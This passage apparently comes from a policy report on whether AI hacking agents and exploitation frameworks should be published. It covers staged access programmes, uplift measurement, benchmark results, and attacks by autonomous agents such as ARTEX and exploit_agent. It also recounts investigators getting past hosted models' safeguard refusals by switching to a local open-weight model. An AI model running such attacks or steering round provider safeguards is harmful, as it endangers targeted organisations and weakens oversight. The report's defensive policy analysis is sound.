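Agents that find new flaws are a different case, and restricting access to them has had visible results. No single maker can be notified about an agent's general ability to break into software, but each flaw it finds can be reported to the maker of the affected product. Defenders who run the agent first can therefore use it to produce a list of specific repairs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Happe and colleagues attribute 271 fixes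 in a single Firefox release to Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time the programme expanded to 200 members. OpenAI likewise reported the flaws it used to demonstrate GPT-6 Cyber, including 81 in Firefox, and the owners of the affected software patched them before the announcement.

These figures count flaws found or fixed, which is easier than measuring attacks prevented. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding vulnerabilities was "easier than ever". People still have to confirm each report and write and distribute the repair, and volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations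 that help those projects fix the flaws found. A waiting period probably helps most when the people who receive the reports also get help with the repairs.

An academic team could copy this on a small scale by running its agent on widely used software, reporting the flaws it finds, and publishing the agent's code once those flaws are patched. But the team usually works with a model that others can also use. If most of the skill comes from the model, someone else may find the same flaws while the team waits for the patches.

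### Notifying governments and defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government appoint a coordinator to receive evidence that an AI system has acquired a dangerous ability. The coordinator would assess each report and pass the important ones to "defenders", which include government agencies, AI companies and the firms that rent out computing power. The aim is to give them as much time as possible to respond before the ability becomes public. CERT did a similar job for individual software flaws.

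In one of the proposal's worked examples, an AI developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks and reports it, and the government and the developer then use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. Glasswing later did something similar, but a private company chose the recipients, whereas a public body would choose them under the proposal. The coordinator would not need the power to forbid publication, so this is a much milder measure than a review board.

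The proposal is easier to apply to large AI companies than to people who develop frameworks. O'Brien and colleagues want to start with the most advanced models, though they note that additional software can also bring out dangerous abilities in a weaker model, and that more people may later need to report. Many of the experts they interviewed thought current definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. They warn that vagueness could make companies report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, for fear that a report would not have legal protection. The definition they borrowed, from a 2023 executive order, covers models that enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws. Every framework in this field automates exploitation, so "powerful" would have to exclude the routine ones. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025,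 which ended the reporting requirement that O'Brien and colleagues had hoped to strengthen.

Even with a clear definition, a government that received a report about a framework like AutoPentest-DRL could do little beyond reminding people to install patches. Notification makes more sense for an agent that can find new flaws or attack power stations, because agencies could arrange early tests and warn particular operators.

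### Defenders who get refused

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of restricted access hurting a defender. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Fable both blocked the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the security team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers. The team finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

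Hugging Face stresses that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to have their own capable model ready before an attack. That is sensible advice for a firm with the hardware and staff to follow it, but it depends on somebody publishing the weights of capable models, which a strict access policy would discourage.

After the incident, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered investigators a verified way around the safeguards. Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue now cover responding to break-ins, which addresses part of her complaint. But the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several groups of servers in one weekend. Even a two-day decision on an application would come too late, so a company has to apply before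 it needs help. Anthropic also requires outside specialists to get separate approval for client work, and it aims to decide in about a week.

### Private gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves who counts as a defender. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant it refuses can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. OpenAI tells customers that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval.

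The rules favour established organisations. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or for Daybreak Red, although people working alone have long found flaws and written exploits for public tools. New firms have trouble too, because they need a record of work to get access and may need the tools to build one. The rules are strict because a criminal can register a company more easily than fake a year of audited testing, but they still put newcomers at a disadvantage against firms that may be no more trustworthy.

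Members also have to trust a company that may become their competitor. In autumn 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members with personal accounts that it would use their session data to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that they would be training a rival. OpenAI later told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of model training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

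Happe and colleagues also worry that users in Europe and poorer countries depend on decisions made elsewhere, because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. Governments can intervene too, as the White House did in April 2026 when it opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. Happe and colleagues suggest international oversight as an alternative but think the current rivalry between states makes it unlikely.

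A biosecurity-style board could at least publish its criteria and hear appeals from people it refused. It would also have to do work that Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for, such as checking identities and watching for misuse after approval. Without funding for this work, a board that recommended tiered access would probably have to leave vetting to the companies.

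## How much a released framework adds to Metasploit

A reviewer deciding whether a framework should be published needs to know what it lets people do that they can't already do with Metasploit and other free tools. Developers have reported many success rates since 2018, but they usually compare their program with another program or with random choice. None of the studies below tested the same people with and without a framework on a set of targets, so its effect on a real attacker is unknown. Attackers did use published frameworks in 2026, but the reports do not establish what those attackers would have managed without them.

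### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the result an operator gets with the framework minus the result the same operator gets without it, in the same time and against the same targets. If S₁ is the share of targets entered with the framework and S₀ is the share entered with only Metasploit and other free tools, then

uplift = S₁ − S₀

In an invented example, a tester using Metasploit alone gets into 20 of 100 test machines in a day. With the framework added, the same tester gets into 26. The uplift is 6 percentage points, and a paper that reported only the 26% would make it look more than four times as large as it is.

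The six-point difference could also be due to chance. If the two figures came from separate groups of 100 similar machines, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points either way, so the framework's true effect could be anywhere from about 6 points worse to 18 points better. An experiment would need roughly 770 machines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. It would need more if each person attacked many machines, because one person's results tend to be similar. The two main benchmarks for language-model agents discussed below have only 33 and 40 tasks.

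A framework can be useful to an attacker without raising the success rate. Suppose an attacker breaks into 20% of the machines they try, with or without the framework, but can try 500 a day with it and only 100 by hand. The framework then raises the number of machines they enter each day from 20 to 100. Speed also matters against a single target, because a faster intrusion leaves defenders less time to react. And if the framework lets people with no training reach the same 20%, it increases the number of possible attackers.

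An average across all users would hide how much the benefit varies with skill. An expert who already knows which module to launch may only save some time, while a novice who could break into 2 machines alone might break into 15 with the framework's help. Novices presumably far outnumber experts, but experts can attack better-defended targets, so a reviewer needs separate figures for each group.

The comparison also changes with time. In 2018 the alternative to a new framework was Metasploit and its documentation. By late 2026 the alternative also included many published agents and language models that anyone can download. The same framework would therefore add less today than in 2018.

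### What the early simulations measured

Schwartz compared three learning programs with one that chose its actions at random, and also published the results in a 2019 paper with Hanna Kurniawati. Each program trained for two minutes on a simulated network of up to 16 machines. It then made 30 attempts to reach the valuable machines, with at most 500 actions per attempt. The program that used a neural network succeeded in every attempt on all three test networks, while the random program succeeded in 53%, 97% and 40% of its attempts.

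Even a 97% success rate can mean little in a simulator, because an attacker allowed 500 actions with nobody watching can get in by trying almost everything. The trained programs' clearer advantage was that they needed far fewer actions, but they did worse as the networks grew. Two of the three methods declined quickly beyond 18 machines. The third held up until 33 but was worse than random choice at 43. When Schwartz added more exploits to the 18-machine network, the neural network did little better than chance. Longer training would probably have helped, since every program had only two minutes.

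Random choice is a weak baseline because no human attacker works that way. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Becker, Reti and colleagues, 2024) uses a better one, Penbox, an automated tool that runs standard security programs in an order set by a decision tree. The researchers extended Schwartz's simulator and compared Penbox with learning programs. They designed three small scenarios and shuffled the machines' addresses to make 24 versions of each. The table gives the number of versions each program solved and the average number of actions it took.

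| Scenario (fewest possible actions) | Penbox | Q-learning | A3C trained on one scenario | A3C trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws (9) | 24 solved, 17.5 actions | 24 solved, 12.4 actions | 24 solved, 17.4 actions | 24 solved, 22.3 actions |
| Intercepting passwords (6) | 24 solved, 21.5 actions | 14 solved, 11.0 actions | 24 solved, 6.5 actions | 24 solved, 11.6 actions |
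| Using passwords found after a break-in (6) | 24 solved, 23.5 actions | 16 solved, 10.5 actions | 24 solved, 13.5 actions | 24 solved, 21.5 actions |

Q-learning keeps a table that rates each action in each situation, and its averages count only the versions it solved. In A3C, several copies of a program train at once and share what they learn. Penbox and both A3C programs solved everything, so learning did not raise the success rate above the decision tree's. Learning did save actions in the two password scenarios, which matters because extra actions take time and make an attack easier to detect. In the scenario closest to what DeepExploit does, launching exploits against vulnerable software, the specialised A3C program needed about a tenth of an action fewer than Penbox on average, and the A3C program trained on everything needed five more.

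Becker and colleagues also tested DQN, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. Schwartz's neural network, also a DQN, had succeeded on every attempt, but Schwartz had trained and tested it on the same computer network. Becker's team trained 384 DQN programs on two versions of one scenario, and none produced an acceptable result. The team thinks switching between versions undid what the programs had learned. A3C did better, but in the software-flaw scenario it had to train on 20 of the 24 versions before it could solve the remaining four.

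The team conceded that a plain list matching exploits to services, like the one PentestChain later used, might make reinforcement learning "superfluous" in that scenario. Therefore, the learned part of such a framework may add little to what its user can do.

### The gap between simulation and real machines

A simulator leaves out most of what makes a network hard to attack. Becker and colleagues report that their programs never encountered connection failures, crashes, timeouts or active defences. The programs also worked only on networks with the same number of machines as those they were trained on. Real networks may contain firewalls, staff who respond to alarms, and honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract intruders.

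Even a minor difference between the training machine and the target can make a learned policy fail. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this on virtual machines, which run real software and are closer to an actual target than Schwartz's simulator. They set up 20 machines, each with a different known flaw, and trained a separate policy on each. They then made three copies of each machine, keeping the flaw but changing details such as the operating system version and the other services on the machine.

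April, an earlier framework, broke into 14% of the altered machines, and a standard reinforcement-learning method broke into 44%. Both had performed well on the original machines, but they had learned to recognise features unrelated to the flaw, so they failed when those features changed. The team's method, which trained on many artificial variations of each machine, succeeded 92% of the time.

The 92% is at least 48 points above the results of other learning programs, but Zhou and colleagues had no human participants, so it is little evidence of how much the framework would help a person. The frameworks chose among scans and Metasploit exploits, and a trained tester who finds vulnerable software would probably recognise it on a machine with a different operating system version. With Metasploit alone, such a tester might have broken into nearly all the altered machines, leaving little room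 for uplift, while a novice might have broken into very few and could have gained a lot from the framework.

The policies also had trouble with new flaws. Adapting them to a different flaw took about 40 minutes of further training on average with the new method, compared with 67 minutes from scratch. Metasploit keeps gaining modules, so such a framework would need continual updates. The test machines had no honeypots or complicated network behaviour, and the team calls them "somewhat idealized".

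### Results for language-model agents

These reinforcement-learning studies are now mostly of historical interest, because most newer frameworks rely on a language model. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a small open-weight language model and tested it on AutoPenBench, which has 33 penetration-testing tasks, and Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

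The team tested the model before and after the training. Its success rate rose from 3.0% (one task) to 24.2% (eight tasks) on AutoPenBench, and from 7.5% (three tasks) to 15.0% (six tasks) on Cybench. Both stages of the training mattered, since the model solved only three AutoPenBench tasks when trained with either stage alone.

But an attacker in 2025 could also use commercial models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved nine AutoPenBench tasks without this special training, one more than Pentest-R1. On Cybench, Gemini solved only four tasks, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Pentest-R1's six. Someone with access to both commercial models would therefore have had little more success with the released one. However, Pentest-R1 ran on the user's own computer, where no company could refuse requests or cut off access. Its uplift was therefore greatest for people whom the large companies would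 have blocked.

Releasing Pentest-R1 today would add much less than it did in August 2025, because a user can now download a far more capable general model, such as the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Happe and Cito's agent cochise improved greatly with a new generation of models, whereas PentestChain rarely needs its model for an attack. How much the framework adds therefore depends on whether the task is to recognise well-known software or to work out something new.

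Patel and Almaiah tested PentestChain on five kinds of target. It confirmed an average of 12 exploits on an old Linux machine built for practice, three on a collection of vulnerable websites, and one on an old Windows machine. It confirmed none on a second practice site or on a modern Linux server with mostly up-to-date software. On the Windows machine, it confirmed two exploits in one run and none in the next, probably because the firewall settings differed. A full run on the old Linux machine took about 22 minutes, with no fees from model providers.

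Four of the five targets were deliberately vulnerable, so the results apply more to badly neglected machines than to typical business networks. PentestChain failed against the one modern server, as one would expect of a framework that relies on old exploits, though a single test can't establish a success rate. Patel and Almaiah describe PentestChain as comparable to frameworks that use expensive models, but this is still a prediction because they had not yet run those frameworks on the same targets. They also planned to test the small model without the exploit table, and they expect the number of successful break-ins to collapse.

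PentestChain introduces no new exploits, and its developers say the added risk is "one of accessibility and scale". That seems right, since an experienced Metasploit user could launch the same modules, though more slowly. Testing beginners and experienced users would show how much each group gains from the framework, but experiments so far have measured only what PentestChain does by itself.

### Comparisons with people

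Some studies involve people but don't measure how much a program helps them. Becker and colleagues cite 2018 work by Niculae and colleagues, who modeled penetration testing as a formal game and found that reinforcement learning could beat people at finding the most efficient sequence of actions. A program that beats people can still add nothing for an expert who would have won the game more slowly, and one that loses to experts can still be a great help to a beginner.

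Research on AutoPenBench compared agents working alone with agents that had human help. According to Patel and Almaiah, the agents did far worse alone. This result supports caution about claims of full automation, at least for 2024 models. The comparison doesn't measure how much an agent adds to what a person can do, which is what reviewers need to know.

The 2024 team that tested a GPT-4 agent on known vulnerabilities estimated that it cost an average of $3.52 per run and was about 2.8 times cheaper than human labour. A criminal with a fixed budget could therefore attempt more attacks. But the team did not base the comparison on testers doing the same job with Metasploit, and the price of using a model has changed since.

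A trial that measured uplift directly would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could recruit beginners and professional testers, randomly assign half of each group to use the framework, and give everyone Metasploit, the same amount of time and the same isolated test networks. Participants without the framework should be allowed to use any public language model, because real attackers could. The targets should include patched and monitored machines, and the researchers should record detection as well as success. Recruiting enough professionals would be the main expense. Requiring such a trial from every author would exclude most university groups, so a review board would probably have to fund trials itself or require them for only a few frameworks.

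### Attacks with published frameworks

Attacks are more realistic than tests, but they have no comparison group. A break-in with a framework is like one of the 26 machines in the invented example. To tell whether it belongs among the extra six, an investigator would have to know whether the same attacker could have broken in with other tools.

Google's threat-intelligence staff published the most important reports, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) on 30 October and *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. The first covers recent intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar agent frameworks. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes activity that involved two open-source frameworks, Cairn and PentAGI, and targeted an aerospace organisation in the United States and organisations across Asia.

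In these cases, the framework gave the attackers ready-made software for running an attack through a language model, which they would otherwise have had to write. Much of the skill must have come from the model. PentAGI can run on a small local model, but Patel and Almaiah say it assumes a premium one for serious work. Both programs can use attack tools that were already public, so their developers did not have to supply new exploits. The operators presumably chose the victims, and an aerospace organisation looks more like a deliberate choice than the result of a random search. Otto describes the organisations as targets but does not say how many attacks succeeded.

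The attackers' decision to use the frameworks is some evidence of uplift, probably in speed or convenience. It is weaker evidence that the frameworks made attacks more likely to succeed, because people use tools to save effort even when they could manage without them. Google also found a group linked to China that was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Such a group would lose some time if every public framework disappeared, but it could still attack.

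The break-in at Thailand's finance ministry is more troubling because it succeeded. Happe and colleagues report that the intruder used an open-source agent in the 2026 attack. The developers' decision to publish its code therefore contributed to a real intrusion. How much it contributed depends on the ministry's defences. If the intruder entered through an old flaw with a public exploit, Metasploit might have been enough. If the agent found a route through several machines that the intruder would have missed, the framework and its model are much more to blame. The operator still had to choose the ministry and start the agent, and the case alone doesn't show whether that person was a beginner or an expert saving time.

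Google's most prominent case involved a different kind of system, which its analysts named "exploit_agent". Otto reports that Russian-speaking attackers used it against French websites in media, entertainment and education. The system compared software before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it. Google believes this was the first cyberattack in which no human took part in any stage of the intrusion. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that, as recently as September, the company had not seen a fully autonomous attack.

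This system wrote its own exploits instead of picking them from a library, so little of its ability came from Metasploit modules. It relied on several language models, some of them among the most advanced available, and on the software that connected them. Its operators had to set it up and give it access to the models. The case shows what some attackers can build, but it is poor evidence of how much a published framework that launches old exploits would help them. Google's analysts also found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, so they may do less harm to an organisation with good monitoring than to one without it.

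Google has a commercial interest in the subject. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which Google published on the same day as the November report, promotes its own AI defence product. This interest is a reason to be careful with phrases such as "critical inflection point", but not to doubt that the attacks happened, since Google can see a great deal of hostile activity.

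Anthropic offers some evidence that connecting the steps of an attack can matter more than having many techniques. It gave its maximum risk score, 100, to an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as groups it rated medium-risk. They stood out because they had an AI agent orchestrate the techniques. Anthropic expects the software around the model to become the main difference between attackers. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells models, and the score is its own judgement. But the argument is plausible, so a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a framework merely because every exploit in it is old.

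There appear to be no publicly documented attacks that used a classical reinforcement-learning framework such as DeepExploit or AutoPentest-DRL, although DeepExploit has been known since 2018 and attackers have had years to try it. One reason for the lack of cases may be that DeepExploit works badly outside its training conditions, and another may be that Metasploit and ordinary scripts already did the job. Investigators may also be unable to tell what launched a module, as with AutoSploit. The lack of cases is therefore modest evidence that these frameworks give attackers little uplift. This evidence does not apply to language-model agents, which are the frameworks that do appear in the reports.

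### Whether published exploit code speeds up attacks

If publishing an exploit causes most of the attacks that will ever use it, a framework that launches the same exploit years later can cause fewer additional attacks.

In a 2012 study, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at the security company Symantec, used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000. This is strong evidence that far more attackers use a flaw once it is public. The study does not separate the effect of exploit code from that of the announcement or the patch, because the three often appear close together.

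A patch alone can be enough for a skilled attacker to work out an exploit, because it shows which part of the program was wrong. In 2006 Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that attacks spiked when a software maker patched a flaw that had been secret until then. The system in Google's November report automated the work of turning a patch into an exploit. Withholding exploit code after a patch comes out therefore gains defenders less time than it used to against attackers who have a similar system.

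Published code can still help attackers who lack such a system, partly because many of the exploits in circulation are useless. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, were patched on 21 October 2026, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. A tested Metasploit module saves both attackers and defenders from sorting through these. A curated library may become more valuable as bad exploits become more common.

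Attackers are also using more flaws before any patch exists. Google counted 22 such flaws in August 2026, up from a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. Frameworks limited to public modules can't explain this rise, because nobody had published modules for flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about. Language models that find flaws may explain part of the rise, and so may better detection, but we can't tell from the count alone how much each contributed.

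Both older studies follow a flaw from the moment it becomes public. A framework like DeepExploit matters later, when the exploit has been in Metasploit for months or years, and its effect depends on how many attackers were held back by not knowing which module to use. Neither study measured that group. A reviewer could estimate it by checking whether, after a popular framework appears, attacks increase more on the old flaws it covers than on similar flaws it does not cover.

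## Whether withholding or withdrawing a framework limits its spread

Publication review can reduce attacks only if withheld frameworks stay hard to get. In autumn 2026 the owners of two popular language-model agents, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, withdrew them after attackers misused them. Copies of both remained available, and ARTEX spread much faster after its withdrawal than before. However, both had already been public for months, so they are weaker evidence about frameworks that are never released.

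### CyberStrikeAI from release to withdrawal

A pseudonymous developer in China published CyberStrikeAI on 8 November 2025. It connects language models to more than 100 existing security tools. Under its instructions, users should test only systems they own or have permission to test. Few people seem to have run it at first. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, a report by Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, lists 21 internet addresses that ran it between 20 January and 26 February 2026, many in China, Singapore and Hong Kong.

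By October, CyberStrikeAI had 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks on GitHub, the code-hosting site, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ThreatBook, a security company, bought the project on 30 September and ended its open-source version on 26 November, according to the company's *News Releases*. It removed the code from GitHub and replaced it with CyberStrikeAI Pro, part of its own RedAgents platform. The withdrawal therefore served ThreatBook's commercial interests as well as responding to the misuse.

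ThreatBook warned users that copies from other sources might be unsafe. Independent copies were still available at the end of November, more than a year after the open-source version became public and about eight months after the press first linked it to a large attack.

### How firmly investigators tie CyberStrikeAI to attacks

That attack was on FortiGate firewalls, which companies use to protect their networks. In *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 of them, in over 55 countries, between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check, not through a flaw in the firewalls. AWS found that the attacker had used at least two commercial language models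 and a collection of custom tools written with AI. AWS's account does not mention CyberStrikeAI.

Team Cymru linked the attacker to CyberStrikeAI through one of the attacker's addresses, which Amazon had shared. In Team Cymru's scan records, the response from the server at that address contained the framework's name. Traffic records showed the same address contacting FortiGate devices. The attacker therefore very probably had the framework installed, but neither record shows which program on the server sent the traffic. Team Cymru last saw CyberStrikeAI there on 30 January, nearly three weeks before the campaign ended. The Hacker News (2026) nevertheless reported that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks". The attacker may have relied mostly on the custom tools that AWS describes.

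The evidence from Japan is firmer because files left on a server tie the framework directly to an operation. In October 2026 TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro, described three servers that attackers had left exposed. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the operator of one server used CyberStrikeAI to divide an attack among 44 agents. The platform had produced a report in the same format on each of at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. TrendAI says only that these organisations underwent "validation activity", which seems to mean tests for weaknesses, so 19 is not a count of break-ins. The operators of the other two servers relied more on their own skill, and TrendAI found no evidence that the three cases shared an operator.

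Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported in November on attacks against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. Once inside a network, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI to go from exploring it to taking full control. This is the clearest report of the framework contributing to a successful intrusion. Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies also issued warnings that month, but they listed CyberStrikeAI with ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI without establishing what each framework did. ThreatBook had good grounds for its decision by late November, even though the largest of these campaigns has the weakest link to its product.

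### ARTEX after its developer removed it

ARTEX is another agent by a pseudonymous developer, Autumn-27, who writes in Chinese and released it on GitHub in 2026. The user connects a language model, and ARTEX creates a group of agents to carry out different parts of an attack.

From late September, attackers targeted at least nine South Korean banks. The security company CrowdStrike said on 7 October that the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China who had used ARTEX and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that the developer, Autumn-27, announced on 8 October that ARTEX would become closed-source because of misuse, with no further public versions or support. Its GitHub page came down at about the same time. The developer said ARTEX was meant to help organisations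 test their security, and denied responsibility for illegal use. Public accounts describe the removal as the developer's own decision, with no order from GitHub or a government.

Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop attackers from using it. The FBI warned in November that they had targeted hospitals, governments, banks, telecommunications companies and others around the world, and that ARTEX could complete an intrusion in a few hours. Cox (2026) reported in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* that the users appeared to include Chinese spies as well as criminals looking for money.

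Other people also kept distributing it. Cox interviewed several of them and asked about requests to take their copies down. One answer is the title of the newsletter that announced the interviews, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026). Somebody had published an English translation on the day the original disappeared. By 24 November, the translation alone had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). In under seven weeks, it had collected about five times as many forks as CyberStrikeAI had in eleven months.

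### How to read the count of consoles

ARTEX users control it through a web console that they have to host themselves. Every version of the console, including renamed copies, has the same browser-tab icon. The security company Intezer searched internet scan records covering 1 June to 24 November 2026 for that icon and found consoles at 8,427 addresses. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Fewer than ten new addresses a week appeared in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after 8 October.

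The figures show that the removal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, but not that it caused the increase. The Hacker News writes that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and "the opposite happened", but ARTEX was already spreading quickly, and the bank attacks had just made it famous. By subtraction, 831 consoles appeared before the removal. Few of these appeared in August, so most probably date from September and the first week of October, which would mean well over 100 a week. Nobody knows how many consoles would have appeared if the original had stayed online. There might have been fewer, because the removal itself made news, or more, because the original would have been easier to find and its author would have kept improving it.

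The language of the consoles is better evidence that copies contributed to the growth. Of the consoles with a readable title, 19% had an English interface. The English translation did not exist until the day of the removal, so these operators presumably got ARTEX from someone other than its author.

The existence of a console also doesn't show that it was used in an attack. Many belong to researchers and authorised testers, and some operators may have installed ARTEX out of curiosity and never aimed it at anything. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the roughly 1,400 consoles found by early November sat alongside other malicious tools. That suggests criminal use of some of them, but professional testers have many of the same tools, and the figure doesn't show how most of the consoles were used.

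Counting by address introduces further errors. When an operator moves to a new server, the scans count two consoles instead of one. Such moves may be common, since the median console was reachable for only eight days and only 1,458 lasted 30 days or more. Bishop Fox, another security company, recommends starting a search with icons but notes that many decoy servers carry the icons of real products. On the other hand, the scans miss any console its operator has hidden from the public internet.

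The number online at one time is less affected when consoles move. Intezer found about 4,200 consoles in the last week of its data. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported 1,465 exposed machines on 5 November for Censys, a company that scans the internet. The two companies used different scans nearly three weeks apart, so the gap between their figures does not measure growth. But even the lower figure means more than a thousand consoles were reachable four weeks after the removal.

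### Withdrawing a framework and never releasing it

An author only has to keep the files private to withhold a framework, but needs the cooperation of everyone who has a copy to recall one. The failure to recall ARTEX is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if Autumn-27 had never published it.

Recalls also tend to come late. ThreatBook and Autumn-27 both acted after attacks had been in the news, when many people had a copy and many more wanted one. If CyberStrikeAI's first developer had withdrawn it in February, when Team Cymru had found only 21 addresses, fewer people would have had a copy to pass on. However, ARTEX's English translator shows that one willing person can be enough to keep a framework spreading.

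Withdrawing a framework at least ends the original author's updates. This would matter for a framework like DeepExploit, which needs further training to make good use of new Metasploit modules. It matters less for an agent, since the user can connect a better model and other people can keep developing the code. By early December, the security company ReversingLabs had analysed 184 versions of ARTEX that operators had built from 11 separate copies.

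If ARTEX had never been released, its users could still have chosen Cairn, PentAGI or CyberStrikeAI, which were already public. ARTEX was by far the most widely installed framework of its kind in Intezer's data, though also the newest. Some of that popularity must come from the publicity, and the data undercounts Cairn and PentAGI because both were online before June. Still, people chose ARTEX when they could have used the older frameworks for free, so it probably offered them something extra, perhaps only convenience. Withholding a framework like this denies attackers only that extra benefit, which is much smaller than everything they do with the framework.

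### How quickly others rebuild withheld work

The value of withholding a framework depends on how long others take to build a substitute. A few researchers have kept their agents private, including four of the teams in Happe and Cito's audit. The best-known example is the 2024 team that withheld the code and instructions of its GPT-4 agent. Outsiders cannot compare later agents with one they have never seen, so it is hard to say when others caught up. By November 2025, anyone could download CyberStrikeAI and run it on models much stronger than GPT-4. If CyberStrikeAI running on those models was at least as capable as the 2024 agent, which seems likely, withholding that agent delayed a substitute by less than two years.

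The timing is known more exactly for GPT-2, although it was a text generator, not an attack tool. Two computer scientists published their copy of the full model six months after OpenAI first withheld it. They worked from the published method, as anyone rebuilding a framework from a research paper would.

The FortiGate attacker needed even less time. According to Assured (2026), in December 2025 the attacker was using HexStrike, a public tool that lets language models operate security software. Within eight weeks the attacker had moved to a self-built system that sent data from victims' networks to language models and received plans for the next steps. AWS rated this person or small group as having low to medium technical skill, and AI wrote most of the system's code.

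The attacker had already used a public tool and knew what such a system should do, so this is not a pure case of rebuilding withheld work. AWS found that the attacker's custom scanning tool failed in unusual situations, and that the attacker could not repair an exploit that went wrong. A well-made framework might have helped this attacker much more. But the attacker's AI-written plans referred to academic research on offensive agents, so a paper published without code may help more people than it used to, because a reader who could not have turned its ideas into a program in 2023 can now ask a language model to do it.

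Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a malware framework that a single skilled developer built quickly with a commercial AI programming tool. It was good enough that analysts first attributed it to a coordinated team. VoidLink suggests that the amount of programming involved is no longer much of an obstacle to rebuilding an agent like ARTEX, but it does not show how long that would take, because malware and exploitation frameworks do different jobs.

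Withholding probably lasts longest against people who cannot build a substitute even with this help, because they have to wait for somebody else to build and publish one. A criminal group that builds its own framework may keep it private, which leaves the least skilled attackers without one. The risk for a reviewer is that another enthusiast publishes something similar first, as the CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX developers each did within about a year.

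### Why pathogens are harder to copy

If the journals had published the H5N1 methods in full and then withdrawn them, readers would have kept their copies, as users of a withdrawn framework do. But each new person who wanted to misuse the methods would also have needed a laboratory, the virus and the skill to work with it, whereas each new user of ARTEX needs only the download and access to a language model.

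A failed attempt also sets an attacker back less in software than in virology. The FortiGate attacker's notes record repeated failures against services that owners had patched and connections they had closed. Each time, the attacker moved on to an easier target, and eventually broke into hundreds of firewalls despite being unable to solve most of the problems encountered. Someone with as little skill in virology would probably fail, because each failed experiment uses up time and materials, and there is no long list of easier experiments that lead to the same virus.

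A government can also control physical materials after the methods are public, as the US does through its registration rules for dangerous pathogens. For an exploitation agent, the nearest equivalent to those materials is the language model it runs on. If the company providing the model recognises an attack, it can close the attacker's account even when the agent's code is widely available, but this won't stop an attacker who has switched to an open-weight model.

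For now, keeping a method private delays someone trying to make a pathogen, who still has most of the work to do, but it delays a software attacker mainly until a substitute is released. A review board that expected the same protection in both fields would overestimate what it could achieve with software. The difference may shrink as biological work becomes cheaper and AI gives better laboratory advice.

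### What a delay could be worth

If an author withholds a framework for a time T, and somebody else publishes a comparable one after a time R, then

time gained = the smaller of T and R

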